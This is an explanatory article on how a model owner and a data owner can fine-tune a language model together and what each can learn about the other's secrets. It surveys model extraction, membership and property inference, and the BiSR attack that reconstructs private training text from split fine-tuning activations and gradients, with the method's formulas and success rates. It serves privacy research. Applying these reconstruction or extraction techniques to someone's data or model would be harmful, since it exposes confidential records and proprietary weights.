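# What a model owner and a data owner can learn about each other when they fine-tune a model together

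## How a model owner and a data owner can fine-tune together

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller body of text that suits one purpose, such as a hospital's referral letters or a bank's correspondence with its customers. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. The model owner holds the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, and the data owner holds the text. The two owners are often different organisations. If the weights are public, the data owner can download them and train in private. The harder case is when both the weights and the text are secret, and each side wants the finished model without handing over what it holds.

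A model owner and a data owner can fine-tune a model together in four main ways, which differ in what passes between them: the text, the weights, the intermediate results of the computation, or a few layers of the model with a reduced copy of the rest.

### What happens during fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first part, the embedding layer, replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, transforms the result, and passes a new vector to the next layer. The vectors passed between layers are called activations. After the last transformer layer, a linear layer turns each vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are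 the model's prediction of what comes next.

Training measures the difference between the model's prediction and the actual text as a loss. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient describes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The computer calculates it backwards through the stack. It uses the gradient at a layer's output to calculate the gradients for that layer's weights and input, then uses the input gradient to repeat the calculation for the layer below. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and takes the next batch of text.

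The private text is often instruction data, which pairs requests with the answers the finished model should give. For example, a hospital might pair a referral letter and a request to summarise it with a summary written by one of its doctors. Both the request and the answer can be confidential.

Many fine-tuning jobs do not change all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and learns a change to it, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much smaller matrices, together called a LoRA update. If *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers. If *B* is 4,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,000, the update holds 64,000. This makes the update easy to store and send. However, *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) points out that whoever computes the update still needs the weights of the entire model, so the two owners must still settle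 who may see the weights and who may see the data.

### What each side has to protect

The weights are valuable to the model owner because training them is expensive. Xiao and colleagues (2023) cited an estimate of more than $4 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and training costs have grown since. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes weights as a valuable proprietary asset that vendors cannot disclose. Anyone with a leaked copy can run the model without paying its owner, and the copy is hard to take back.

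The data owner may have commercial reasons for secrecy, but it often has legal ones too. *PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to protect data during fine-tuning, singles out healthcare and finance as fields where data is both sensitive and regulated. Ordinary contracts reflect these legal duties. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to process protected health information, a category in US health-privacy law, unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum. Even then, they may use only the services that OpenAI designed for such information. A data processing addendum, which OpenAI updated with effect from January 2026, covers personal data more generally.

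### The data owner uploads the data

In the usual commercial arrangement, the data owner sends a file of training examples to a fine-tuning service. The service trains the model on its own machines and keeps the tuned model there, and the data owner sends it prompts. This protects the weights technically, because the data owner never receives them. The service does receive all of the training text, so the data owner has to rely on the service's promises to keep that text secret.

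OpenAI states that since March 2023 it has not trained its models on data that customers send through its programming interface, unless they opt in. Fine-tuning files and jobs stay on its systems until the customer deletes them, and neither qualifies for the "zero data retention" option that OpenAI offers for some other uses. *PrivTune*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that OpenAI claims to delete user data within 30 days. According to OpenAI's current page, it normally keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, but this limit does not apply to uploaded training files. The services agreement also sets a 30-day deletion period, but that period starts when the whole contract ends and does not apply where the law requires OpenAI to keep the data.

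The same agreement limits OpenAI to using customer content for four purposes: providing the service, complying with the law, enforcing its policies and preventing abuse. According to OpenAI's enterprise privacy page, updated in January 2026, only the customer can use its customised model. To protect the model owner, the contract bars customers from reverse engineering the service and, with some exceptions, from using its output to develop competing models. For most breaches by either side, it caps total liability at what the customer paid over the preceding twelve months, although the cap does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The cap might leave a data owner with little protection if its records are worth far more than its annual bill.

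OpenAI is winding down the self-serve version of this arrangement. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job from creating one, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs either. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Other services put a cloud company between the two parties. Microsoft's Foundry service hosts models from OpenAI and other developers on Microsoft's infrastructure. Microsoft's terms say that a customer's training data is not available to those developers, that nobody will use it to train foundation models without the customer's permission, and that the tuned model is exclusive to the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar design for its model-hosting service, Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, the developer delivers its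 model to AWS, which copies the developer's software for running and training the model into accounts that the developer cannot access. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* page says that Bedrock uses the training data only for the fine-tuning job and does not store it afterwards.

A host of this kind keeps the text from the model owner, but it holds both the model and the text, so the two sides have to trust the host instead of each other. The storage rules also don't cover what the tuned model has retained from the text. AWS warns that such a model can reproduce some of its training data in its answers, and advises customers to filter out confidential material before fine-tuning.

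### The model owner sends the weights

In the opposite arrangement, the model owner sends a full copy of the weights, and the data owner fine-tunes them on its own machines. If the data owner also keeps the finished model, the model owner learns nothing about the text. This protects the data the most and the weights the least. The model owner can rely only on a licence, much as the data owner can rely only on a contract when it uploads its text.

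The model's size is also an obstacle. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and Xiao and colleagues estimate that storing and running them takes 350 gigabytes of memory, before any training. LoRA reduces the number of weights that change, but the data owner must still load the rest.

Federated learning extends this arrangement to several data owners. Each receives a copy of the whole model, trains it on its own text, and sends the updated copy, or only the changes, to a central server. The server combines the contributions into a new common model and sends that out for another round. The training text stays with its owner, but every participant has all the weights, so Xiao and colleagues reject federated learning for proprietary models. The returned updates are also a source of information about the text that doesn't exist when a data owner trains alone and returns nothing.

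### Split fine-tuning

In split fine-tuning, the data owner runs the model's first layers (the head) and last layers (the tail), and the model owner runs the layers in between (the body), so neither has the whole fine-tuned model. Research papers usually treat this as a form of split learning, with the data owner as the "client" and the model owner as the "server".

Chen and colleagues use LLaMA2-chat-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 transformer layers, and cut it 2-28-2. The data owner has the embedding layer and the first two transformer layers as the head, and the last two transformer layers and the final output layers as the tail. The model owner keeps the 28 layers in the middle. One training step on a batch of text *x* then runs as follows:

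1. The data owner passes *x* through the head and sends the resulting activations, *a*₁ = head(*x*), up to the model owner.
2. The model owner passes *a*₁ through the 28 middle layers and sends back *a*₂ = body(*a*₁).
3. The data owner passes *a*₂ through the tail to obtain the model's predictions, and compares them with the correct next tokens, the labels, to compute the loss *L*. Nothing crosses the boundary at this point.
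4. The data owner works backwards through the tail. This yields the gradients for the tail's own weights and the gradient of the loss with respect to *a*₂, written ∂*L*/∂*a*₂, which the data owner sends up.
5. The model owner works backwards through the body, which yields the gradients for whatever weights it is training there, and sends back ∂*L*/∂*a*₁. The data owner uses this to update the head.

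Each batch therefore involves four transfers, two of activations and two of gradients. With one data owner and one model owner, the arithmetic is the same as if one machine held the whole model, so the basic protocol does not reduce the model's quality.

The data owner never sends its text to the model owner. But for every batch it sends new numbers computed from that text, and the model owner, as the vendor, normally knows the initial weights of the head and tail. Chen and colleagues developed an attack that turns these numbers back into text. The data owner, in turn, holds four real layers and the embeddings of a model that the vendor wanted to keep private.

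A simpler version of the protocol has no tail on the data owner's side. The data owner sends the activations and the labels, and the model owner computes the loss. That would be tolerable for some tasks, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, where each label is a single word that reveals little about the review. But in language-model training, the label at each position is the next token of the text. In the sentence "The patient has a fever", the label at "The" is "patient", the label at "patient" is "has", and so on. A text with tokens *x*₁ to *x*_T has the labels *x*₂ to *x*_T, so anyone who receives the labels has the whole text except its first token. With instruction data, some trainers count the loss only on the answers, but the labels still contain every answer.

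*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a leak of labels as equivalent to a leak of the raw text, and considers it imperative to compute the loss on the data owner's side. When the data owner holds the tail of the model, activations and gradients are each sent between the two parties twice per step, which doubles the volume of data.

Several data owners can share one body. They may take turns, each passing its trained layers to the next, or they may train in parallel while a server periodically averages their copies. Averaging adds a fifth transfer to the four above, because each data owner sends its trained layers to the server.

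After training, the model remains split between the two owners. To generate an answer, the data owner runs the prompt through the head, the model owner runs the head's output through the body, and the data owner runs the body's output through the tail, which produces one token. The data owner adds that token to the text, and they repeat the process until the answer is complete. The model owner therefore keeps receiving activations for as long as the data owner uses the model.

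### Offsite-tuning

Offsite-tuning replaces this constant exchange with a single transfer in each direction. Xiao and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for cases where the data owner cannot share its text and the model owner cannot share its model.

The model owner first divides the model into an adapter, which consists of a few layers at the two ends, and a large middle section. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "adapter" often means a small module added to a model, but here it means layers of the original model.) The owner then makes an emulator, a compressed substitute for the middle section, mainly by leaving out layers. The emulator has to be close enough to the original to guide training, but poor enough that nobody would want to use it in place of the full model.

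The model owner sends the adapter and the emulator to the data owner, who joins them into a small working model and trains the adapter on the private text while leaving the emulator unchanged. The data owner returns the trained adapter, and the model owner puts it back around the real middle layers. The data owner can then send prompts to the tuned model, as a customer would.

The two parties exchange no activations or gradients during training, and the data owner needs much less hardware. Xiao and colleagues reported up to 5.6 times less memory than full fine-tuning. The drawback for the data owner is that the adapter's gradients pass through the emulator, so they only approximate those of the real model. The returned layers may therefore work less well with the model's real middle layers than they did with the emulator. The model owner receives layers altered by training on the private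 text, and the data owner keeps some of the model's real layers and a rough copy of the rest.

The table sets out the position of each party under these arrangements, including the two variants with a third party or several data owners.

| Arrangement | What the data owner holds or sees | What the model owner holds or sees | Where the finished model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to the model owner | Its text; answers from the tuned model | All weights; all training text; later prompts | With the model owner |
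| Upload to a cloud host | Its text; answers from the tuned model | Its original weights; by the host's terms, no customer text (the host has custody of both) | With the host |
| Weights sent to one data owner | Its text; all weights | Its original weights; nothing about the text unless the data owner returns an update | With the data owner |
| Federated learning | Its own text; all weights; the combined model after each round | All weights; an update from each data owner in each round, if it runs the server | With every participant |
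| Split fine-tuning | Its text and labels; head and tail; activations and gradients that come back from the body | The body; the original head and tail; activations from the head and gradients from the tail | Divided between the two |
| Offsite-tuning | Its text; the adapter; the emulator | All original weights; the trained adapter; later prompts | With the model owner |

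## What counts as learning the other side's secret

Under most of these arrangements, each owner receives something that depends on the other's secret. Whether a secret has leaked depends on what the recipient can work out from what it receives, what it already knew, and what the owners agreed to share.

### Leaks of the data

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy definitions, sorted attacks on training data by what the attacker wants to find out. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its referral letters, the main possibilities are:

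- Membership: the attacker learns whether a particular letter, or any letter about a particular patient, was in the training data. If all the letters concern one disease, this reveals a diagnosis.
- Attributes: the attacker already knows part of a letter, such as the patient's name and age, and learns a missing detail, such as the diagnosis.
- Properties: the attacker learns a fact about the whole collection, such as the share of patients who have HIV.
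- Reconstruction: the attacker recovers the text of a letter, in part or in full.

Salem and colleagues define these attacks as games. In the membership game, a referee draws a training set at random from a larger population of records, trains a model on it and flips a coin. On heads, the referee picks a record from the training set, and on tails, a fresh one from the population. The attacker receives the record and the model, and guesses how the coin fell. Pure guessing would succeed half the time, so only success above that rate is evidence of a leak. The usual measure is the attacker's advantage:

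Adv = (*p* − *G*) / (1 − *G*)

Here *p* is the attacker's success rate and *G* is the rate it could reach from prior knowledge alone. *G* matters a great deal for attributes. If 90% of a hospital's letters concern patients over 60, someone who always guesses "over 60" is right 90% of the time. An attack that is right 92% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2.

A definition of reconstruction also needs to specify how close the attacker's version must be to the original. The usual approach is to choose an error function ℓ and count the attack as successful if ℓ(*z*, *ẑ*) ≤ η, where *z* is the original record, *ẑ* is the attacker's version, and η is the largest error allowed. Full reconstruction means an error of zero. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that partial reconstruction can also be a breach, because a reconstructed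 photograph may reveal a car's licence plate even if the background is wrong. They call the choice of error function and threshold a policy question, which should depend on the smallest leak that would cause someone significant harm.

Membership, meaning whether a record was in the training data, is the least an attacker can learn about a record, because the answer is just yes or no. An attacker who can reconstruct records accurately can also tell which of two candidates was in the training data, by checking which one is closer to the reconstruction. Balle and colleagues note that a defence which hides membership even from someone who knows all the other records therefore also prevents accurate reconstruction. Some defences that are too weak to hide membership can still prevent it.

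Properties of the whole collection need separate treatment. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any one record can change what an observer sees, but it does not hide a pattern that thousands of records share. Such patterns can be sensitive. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a company that would rather not reveal that it mainly serves low-income customers, and a hospital that fears stigma because many of its patients have HIV.

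### Leaks of the weights

An attacker who wants a model can aim for an exact copy or something looser. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out a scale of these goals that researchers still use. Exact extraction, at the top of the scale, means that the attacker obtains the architecture and the value of every weight.

For many networks, nobody can recover the exact weights from the model's answers alone, because different weights can produce identical answers. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2, replaces any negative result with zero, and passes the result on with a weight of 3. An input of 1 gives 6. If the weights are 4 and 1.5 instead, an input of 1 still gives 6, and every other input also gives the same result as before. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the answers either. Different matrices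 can also produce the same LoRA update, because for any invertible matrix *C*, the pair *BC* and *C*⁻¹*A* has the same product as *B* and *A*.

Answers alone can therefore reveal at most the weights up to a transformation of this kind. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction, meaning that the copy gives the same output as the original on every input. To someone who wants to use or sell the model, the copy is worth as much as the exact weights. In split fine-tuning and offsite-tuning, however, the model owner sends the data owner the exact weights of some layers, so the data owner doesn't have to infer everything from answers.

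Copies further down the scale only resemble the original in behaviour. Fidelity is the share of inputs from a chosen population on which the copy and the original agree. Task accuracy is the share on which the copy is correct. These goals conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. If the original is right on 90% of questions, a copy that is right on all of them would agree with it on only 90%.

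Fidelity is also harder to reach by training. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small clothing-image classifier on the original's answers. The copies agreed with the original on about 93% of test images, even when copy and original had started from the same random numbers. On random noise, agreement fell to between 59% and 66%.

The loosest kind of leak is a gain in capability, where the data owner gets a useful model it did not pay for, whether or not that model resembles the original. One can define the gain as the difference between the best model the data owner could build with what it received and the best it could build without it. Offsite-tuning relies on a similar test, in which the emulator is supposed to perform much worse than the full model.

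### What the attacker can do and what it knows

Most research on split fine-tuning assumes an honest-but-curious model owner, who follows the protocol but tries to infer the data owner's text from what it receives. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because interference would make costly training less efficient. A malicious party may send anything, including false gradients or altered weights. Cryptographers also study covert attackers, who cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught, and this may best describe a commercial partner with a reputation to lose.

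Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the architecture and current weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. During split fine-tuning, the model owner has white-box access to the body, but the head and tail change on the data owner's machine. The model owner knows the architecture and initial weights of those parts, but not their weights at any step of the training, which Chen and colleagues call semi-white-box access. This can be a strong position, since Balle and colleagues found in experiments on image classifiers that knowing the initial weights significantly improved reconstruction. The attacker did not need to know the order in which the model had seen its training examples.

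Conversely, the data owner has white-box access to the head and tail and black-box access to the body. This black-box access is broader than that of an ordinary customer, who sends and receives text. In split fine-tuning, the data owner can send the body any vectors it chooses and receives full vectors and gradients in return, which generally makes extraction easier.

Many attacks also need auxiliary data, which is text the attacker already has and can use to train its tools. A model vendor has plenty of text. According to *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025), data with a similar distribution to the private data is enough for effective attacks. Chen and colleagues do not require their auxiliary text to resemble the private text.

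### The ideal case: a trusted third party

Cryptographers judge real protocols against an imaginary case in which both owners completely trust a third party. The model owner gives the third party the weights, *W*, and the data owner gives it the text, *D*. The third party fine-tunes the model in private, gives each owner the output they agreed on, and deletes everything else.

Output leakage is whatever an owner can infer about the other's secret from its own secret and its agreed output. Protocol leakage is anything more that it can infer from the messages of a real protocol. If an owner could have generated a convincing imitation of all those messages from its own secret and output, it has learned nothing new from them, so there is no protocol leakage.

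*Privacy-Preserving Distributed Processing* (2020) expresses what remains in the ideal case as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the model owner's agreed output is *Y*, its output leakage is *I*(*D*; *W*, *Y*). If *T* stands for all the messages that it sees in a real protocol, the total leakage is *I*(*D*; *W*, *Y*, *T*). The difference between the two is the protocol leakage:

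*I*(*D*; *W*, *Y*, *T*) − *I*(*D*; *W*, *Y*) = *I*(*D*; *T* | *W*, *Y*)

A perfect protocol brings this difference to zero. (The formula allows the attacker unlimited computing power. Practical encryption aims at a weaker goal, that nobody with realistic resources can extract anything more from *T*.)

Secure multi-party computation is the field of cryptography that tries to replace the third party with a protocol. Its methods do not change the output, and *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) lists inference from the output among the problems that users have to solve separately. Suppose two colleagues use a perfect protocol to compute their average salary. If one earns $50,000 and the average is $60,000, that person can work out that the other earns $70,000.

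Fine-tuning has the same problem. If the tuned model contained no information about the data owner's text, it would be the same model whatever the text was. A useful output has to depend on the data, so no protocol can remove output leakage. The owners can only change the output itself, for instance by limiting who may send prompts or by adding noise during training. Huang and colleagues likewise consider it impossible to keep every property of a dataset confidential and still produce a useful model. They are more hopeful about protecting particular properties, because the confidential ones often have little to do with the model's purpose. For example, a customer-service model does not need to reflect the customers' incomes.

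Whether a leak counts as output leakage or protocol leakage depends on what the owners agreed. In offsite-tuning, the model owner is supposed to get the tuned model, so whatever the returned adapter reveals about the text is output leakage. If the owners had agreed that only the data owner would benefit from the training, the same information would be protocol leakage. What the emulator reveals about the weights is protocol leakage under either agreement, because the emulator is a by-product of the method. What the model owner learns from activations and gradients in split fine-tuning is also protocol leakage.

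A trusted third party cannot stop the owners from lying about their inputs. A malicious model owner could alter its weights before handing them over, so that the tuned model retains more of the data owner's text. A protocol that imitated the ideal case perfectly would allow the same trick. These leaks happen only when a party is dishonest, and preventing them requires some check on each party's inputs.

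### Hard cases

Suppose that, after fine-tuning, the data owner sends the tuned model thousands of prompts and trains a small model on the answers. The data owner copies task accuracy and capability but obtains no weights, and the small model may often disagree with the original. This is output leakage, because the trusted third party would have supplied the same answers. The model owner can limit the number of answers or rely on a contract term, such as OpenAI's ban on using its output to develop competing models.

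How much the data owner has taken depends on what it could have done alone. Jagielski and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 for an image classifier whose owner had trained it on a billion private images. A copy trained on the classifier's answers reached 64.5% accuracy, while one trained the same way on a public dataset's own labels reached 62.5%, so the attacker gained two percentage points. Language models have since proved vulnerable to copying too. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, with minimal resources. In joint fine-tuning, some of the tuned model's skill came from the data owner's own text, so taking that part back hardly counts as stealing from the model owner.

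In another case, the model owner never sees the text but guesses the client's business from changes in the model's behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to do this. The researchers ran a model on 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this average change to the tuned model's activations as it wrote, it produced text that resembled the training data in format and content. They also gave the results to an AI agent. It did more than twice as well as agents that could only send prompts at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

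After an upload or offsite-tuning, a model owner has the access this method needs. But the 33 models in the study were trained on very uniform data, such as documents about a set of false facts. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, so a client with more varied data might reveal less.

The guess is a leak only if the model owner learns something new from it. A vendor usually knows who its customers are, so it gains nothing by discovering that a hospital trained on medical text, but the make-up of the hospital's patients would be new information. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, with the share of female patients set to 30%, 50% or 70%. They then had each tuned model write thousands of conversations and counted the female patients. Their estimates were off by about one percentage point on average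 when the models had been trained on whole conversations, and by about 14 points when they had been trained only on the doctors' answers. Using auxiliary data to train dozens of comparison models with known ratios cut the 14-point error to about 9.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues have since found that further training can defend effectively against property inference attacks by shifting the model's output towards a ratio chosen in advance (*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, 2026). Any defence against output leakage must change the output.

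Finally, the data owner might learn only the architecture, such as the number of layers and the size of the vectors. That isn't enough to run the model, but Jagielski and colleagues still count the architecture as part of the secret, because finding a good design and training method often costs more than the final training run. Shabbir and colleagues say that knowing the architecture also makes some other attacks more effective. In split fine-tuning, the data owner has to know the design of the layers it runs, though not necessarily how many layers the body has. If the model belongs to a published family, none of this is secret. Otherwise, the architecture is a separate secret, and the owners should agree in advance whether the data owner may learn it.

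### What the usual metrics miss

Researchers often measure reconstruction with ROUGE-L, which compares the attacker's version of a text with the original. It uses their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. Precision, *P*, is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the attacker's version. Recall, *R*, is its length divided by the number of words in the original. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

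For example, an attacker might try to recover the eight-word sentence "The patient Maria Ruiz tested positive for HIV". If the attacker gets only the two name words wrong, six words match, so precision and recall are both 6/8 and the score is 0.75. If the attacker recovers only "Maria Ruiz HIV", precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/8, so the score is only about 0.55, even though this output links the patient's name to HIV and the first one doesn't.

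| Attacker's version | Matching words | ROUGE-L | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient Maria Ruiz tested negative for HIV | 7 | 0.88 | The right patient with the wrong result |
| The patient Anna Lopez tested positive for HIV | 6 | 0.75 | A diagnosis with the wrong patient |
| The patient John Smith tested positive for influenza | 5 | 0.63 | The standard wording of a letter |
| Maria Ruiz HIV | 3 | 0.55 | The patient and the diagnosis |
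| Ruiz HIV | 2 | 0.40 | The surname and the diagnosis |

Someone who knew how the hospital words its letters could have written the "John Smith" version without seeing an activation. Unlike the advantage measure, ROUGE-L does not correct for such prior knowledge.

*Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) reports that its methods reduce the success of reconstruction attacks to below 50 on ROUGE-L's 100-point scale, from between 83 and 94 without a defence. That is a large reduction, but "Ruiz HIV" would score 40. The figures are also averages, so a 40 could mean that the attacker recovered scraps of every text, or 40% of the texts word for word and nothing of the rest. It would be more useful for a data owner to know how often an attacker recovers names, diagnoses or account numbers, and how often it could have guessed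 them.

The measure of weight privacy is even cruder. Shi and colleagues count the layers that the data owner receives, and call this number a proxy. In their tests on OPT-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers, all their designs give the data owner the same four layers at the ends of the model. One design also gives it an emulator, made by keeping eight of the 20 layers in between. If those eight are unaltered, the data owner holds 12 of the model's 24 layers, but a count that includes only the end layers is still four. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the emulator may pose a bigger risk and leave its size for future work.

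The number of layers in the emulator is a useful but weak measure of how much the data owner learns about the model. It doesn't show what the data owner can do with those layers, which might be useless without the rest or might form a good small model. It also doesn't account for whether the weights were secret, since a proprietary model may share many of its layers, almost unchanged, with a public one. And it leaves out what the data owner can learn by querying the layers it doesn't have. For example, a data owner can train a small model on the tuned model's answers without receiving any layers.

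## Recovering the training text from activations and gradients in split fine-tuning

During split fine-tuning, the model owner receives an activation vector and a gradient vector for each token position in the private text. An honest-but-curious model owner can keep these vectors and try to reconstruct the text from them without disturbing the training. Several research groups have recovered most of the private text this way. However, one study found that its attack nearly always failed and concluded that split learning preserves privacy.

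### Why activations identify the text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models produce different activations for different texts, so a set of activations identifies a single text. Billions of tests on six models also found no two texts with the same activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the remaining difficulty is computing the text from its activations efficiently.

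Someone who knows the head's weights can recover the text from left to right, because the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. They run every token in the vocabulary through the head, keep the one that reproduces the first activation, and repeat this for each later position with the tokens already found in place. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token text takes at most 5 million trials, far fewer than the 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, also works one position at a time and provably recovers the exact text.

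In split fine-tuning, the model owner knows the head's original weights but not its current ones, so even the right token doesn't match exactly. Dropout, a training technique that sets random values inside the model to zero, can add to the mismatch. Practical attacks therefore look for the best match. The survey by Liu and colleagues divides them into learning-based attacks, which train a network to convert activations into text, and optimisation-based attacks, which adjust a guess until it reproduces what the data owner sent. (Servers that send false gradients belong to a separate, active category.)

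### How BiSR works

Chen and colleagues published the Bidirectional Semi-white-box Reconstruction (BiSR) attack in 2024. It starts with a learning-based guess and refines it by optimisation, first with the gradients and then with the activations.

**The inversion model.** The model owner passes its auxiliary data through the original head, written head₀, which gives it pairs of activations and the tokens behind them. It then trains a small network *d*, the inversion model, to turn the activations back into tokens. Training looks for the *d* that minimises

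average over auxiliary texts *x* of CrossEntropy(*d*(head₀(*x*)), *x*)

The cross-entropy loss is the same as in ordinary training, except that the correct token is the current one instead of the next one. The model owner then applies *d* to the activations *a*₁ from the data owner to get a first version of the private text.

The inversion model can be simple. Chen and colleagues normally use a single-layer recurrent network that reads the activations in order. In a test on the sixth layer of LLaMA2-chat-7B, this network scored 84 on ROUGE-L, and a linear map scored 77. The recurrent network relied mainly on the activation at the current position and a few before it. After six layers, each token's vector still largely reveals which token it came from.

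**Matching the gradients.** The gradients contain information about the labels. Suppose the tail were only the final linear layer, with one row of weights *W*ᵢ for each token *i* in the vocabulary. If the model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the correct next token is *k*, the gradient at the layer's input is

∂*L*/∂*a*₂ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*W*ᵢ − *W*ₖ

The row of the correct token enters with a minus sign, so the negative gradient points towards it. When the tail also has transformer layers, the gradient passes back through them and the model owner can't read off the token so directly. But it does know *a*₂, because it computed that vector itself. It can feed *a*₂ into the original tail, try out a set of labels *y*′, and calculate the gradient *g*(*y*′) that those labels would cause. BiSR adjusts *y*′ to minimise

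β‖*g*(*y*′) − *g*‖₂ + (1 − β)‖*g*(*y*′) − *g*‖₁

Here *g* is the gradient the data owner sent. The first term measures the straight-line distance between the two gradients, the second adds up the absolute differences between their entries, and β is 0.85. Each *y*′ is a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, which the optimiser can change gradually. The optimiser starts from the inversion model's output.

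In federated learning, gradient attacks often recover the right words in the wrong order, because the gradient of a weight sums contributions from every position in the text. Split fine-tuning removes this obstacle because the gradients arrive separately for each position.

**Matching the activations.** The model owner now converts its current version of the text into embeddings, *e*′, and adjusts them until the original head turns them into something close to the observed activations:

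*e*\* = the *e*′ that minimises *D*(head₀(*e*′), *a*₁)

The distance *D* depends only on the angle between the vectors. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this works better than straight-line distance, especially after the weights have changed. After 800 steps, the attack replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary to produce the final text.

### How much text BiSR recovers

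Chen and colleagues tested BiSR on the open models LLaMA2-chat-7B, GPT2-large and ChatGLM3-6B. By default, the data owner ran the first six transformer layers and the model owner ran the next 21. The data owner also ran the remaining layers, of which LLaMA2 has five. The data owner trained with LoRA for up to 600 steps of two texts each. The auxiliary data consisted of news articles in which GPT-4 had replaced names, dates and similar details with random ones.

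The table gives the ROUGE-L scores for LLaMA2, on the 100-point scale.

| Private text | Inversion model only | With gradient matching | With activation matching | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (names, dates and similar details only) | 95.7 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 85.4 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
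| Everyday practical questions (PIQA) | 82.8 | 89.3 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Programming tasks (CodeAlpaca) | 65.1 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 92.6 |

On the other two models, the full attack scored between 87 and 100.

For the news test, Chen and colleagues scored only the sensitive details and left out common words, which avoids one weakness of ROUGE-L. This was also the easiest of the five tests, because the auxiliary data came from the same collection of news articles. The results for maths and code are better evidence of what a model owner could do with text from another field. On code, the refinements added 27 points. In one example, the inversion model recovered much of a request to write a piece of HTML but garbled the code, which the two matching steps then restored.

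The choice of auxiliary data matters much more if the attacker uses only the inversion model. Chen and colleagues trained inversion models on several datasets and tested each model on the other datasets. Some scores in their table are below 50, although they describe the scores as consistently above it. For the sensitive details in news articles, an inversion model trained on programming tasks scored 39, one trained on practical questions 43, and one trained on Wikipedia 75. A model trained on news articles scored 74 when the details in its training articles were replaced with labels such as "person", and 96 when they were replaced with random details. The inversion model seems to learn what individual tokens look like in the activations, so it often misses names that were absent from its training data. A model owner would therefore want auxiliary data with many different names, but these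 don't have to include the names in the private text.

The results also depend on where the model is split. The inversion model scored above 90 at shallow splits, especially on the larger models, and generally did worse as the data owner kept more layers in the head, though the decline was slight on LLaMA2. The score of an older attack, which searches for a matching text without first training an inversion model, fell from over 60 to about 20. Gradient matching worked better when the tail had fewer layers. A data owner can therefore make the attack harder by running more layers, but this takes more computing power and requires the model owner to hand over more weights.

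Larger batches weakened the two matching steps but made no difference to the inversion model, which recovers each text separately. Chen and colleagues also trained a variant of BiSR to handle noise in the activations.

### Whether fine-tuned weights stay close to the original

BiSR relies on two assumptions, which *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats as weaknesses of split fine-tuning. The first, which Chen and colleagues call the "not-too-far" property, is that fine-tuning leaves the weights close enough to the original that head₀ and tail₀ can stand in for the current head and tail.

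The original weights are valuable to the attacker. Chen and colleagues also tested an inversion model trained on a head with the right architecture but without the original weights. It scored 33 on the practical questions, compared with 83 with the original weights.

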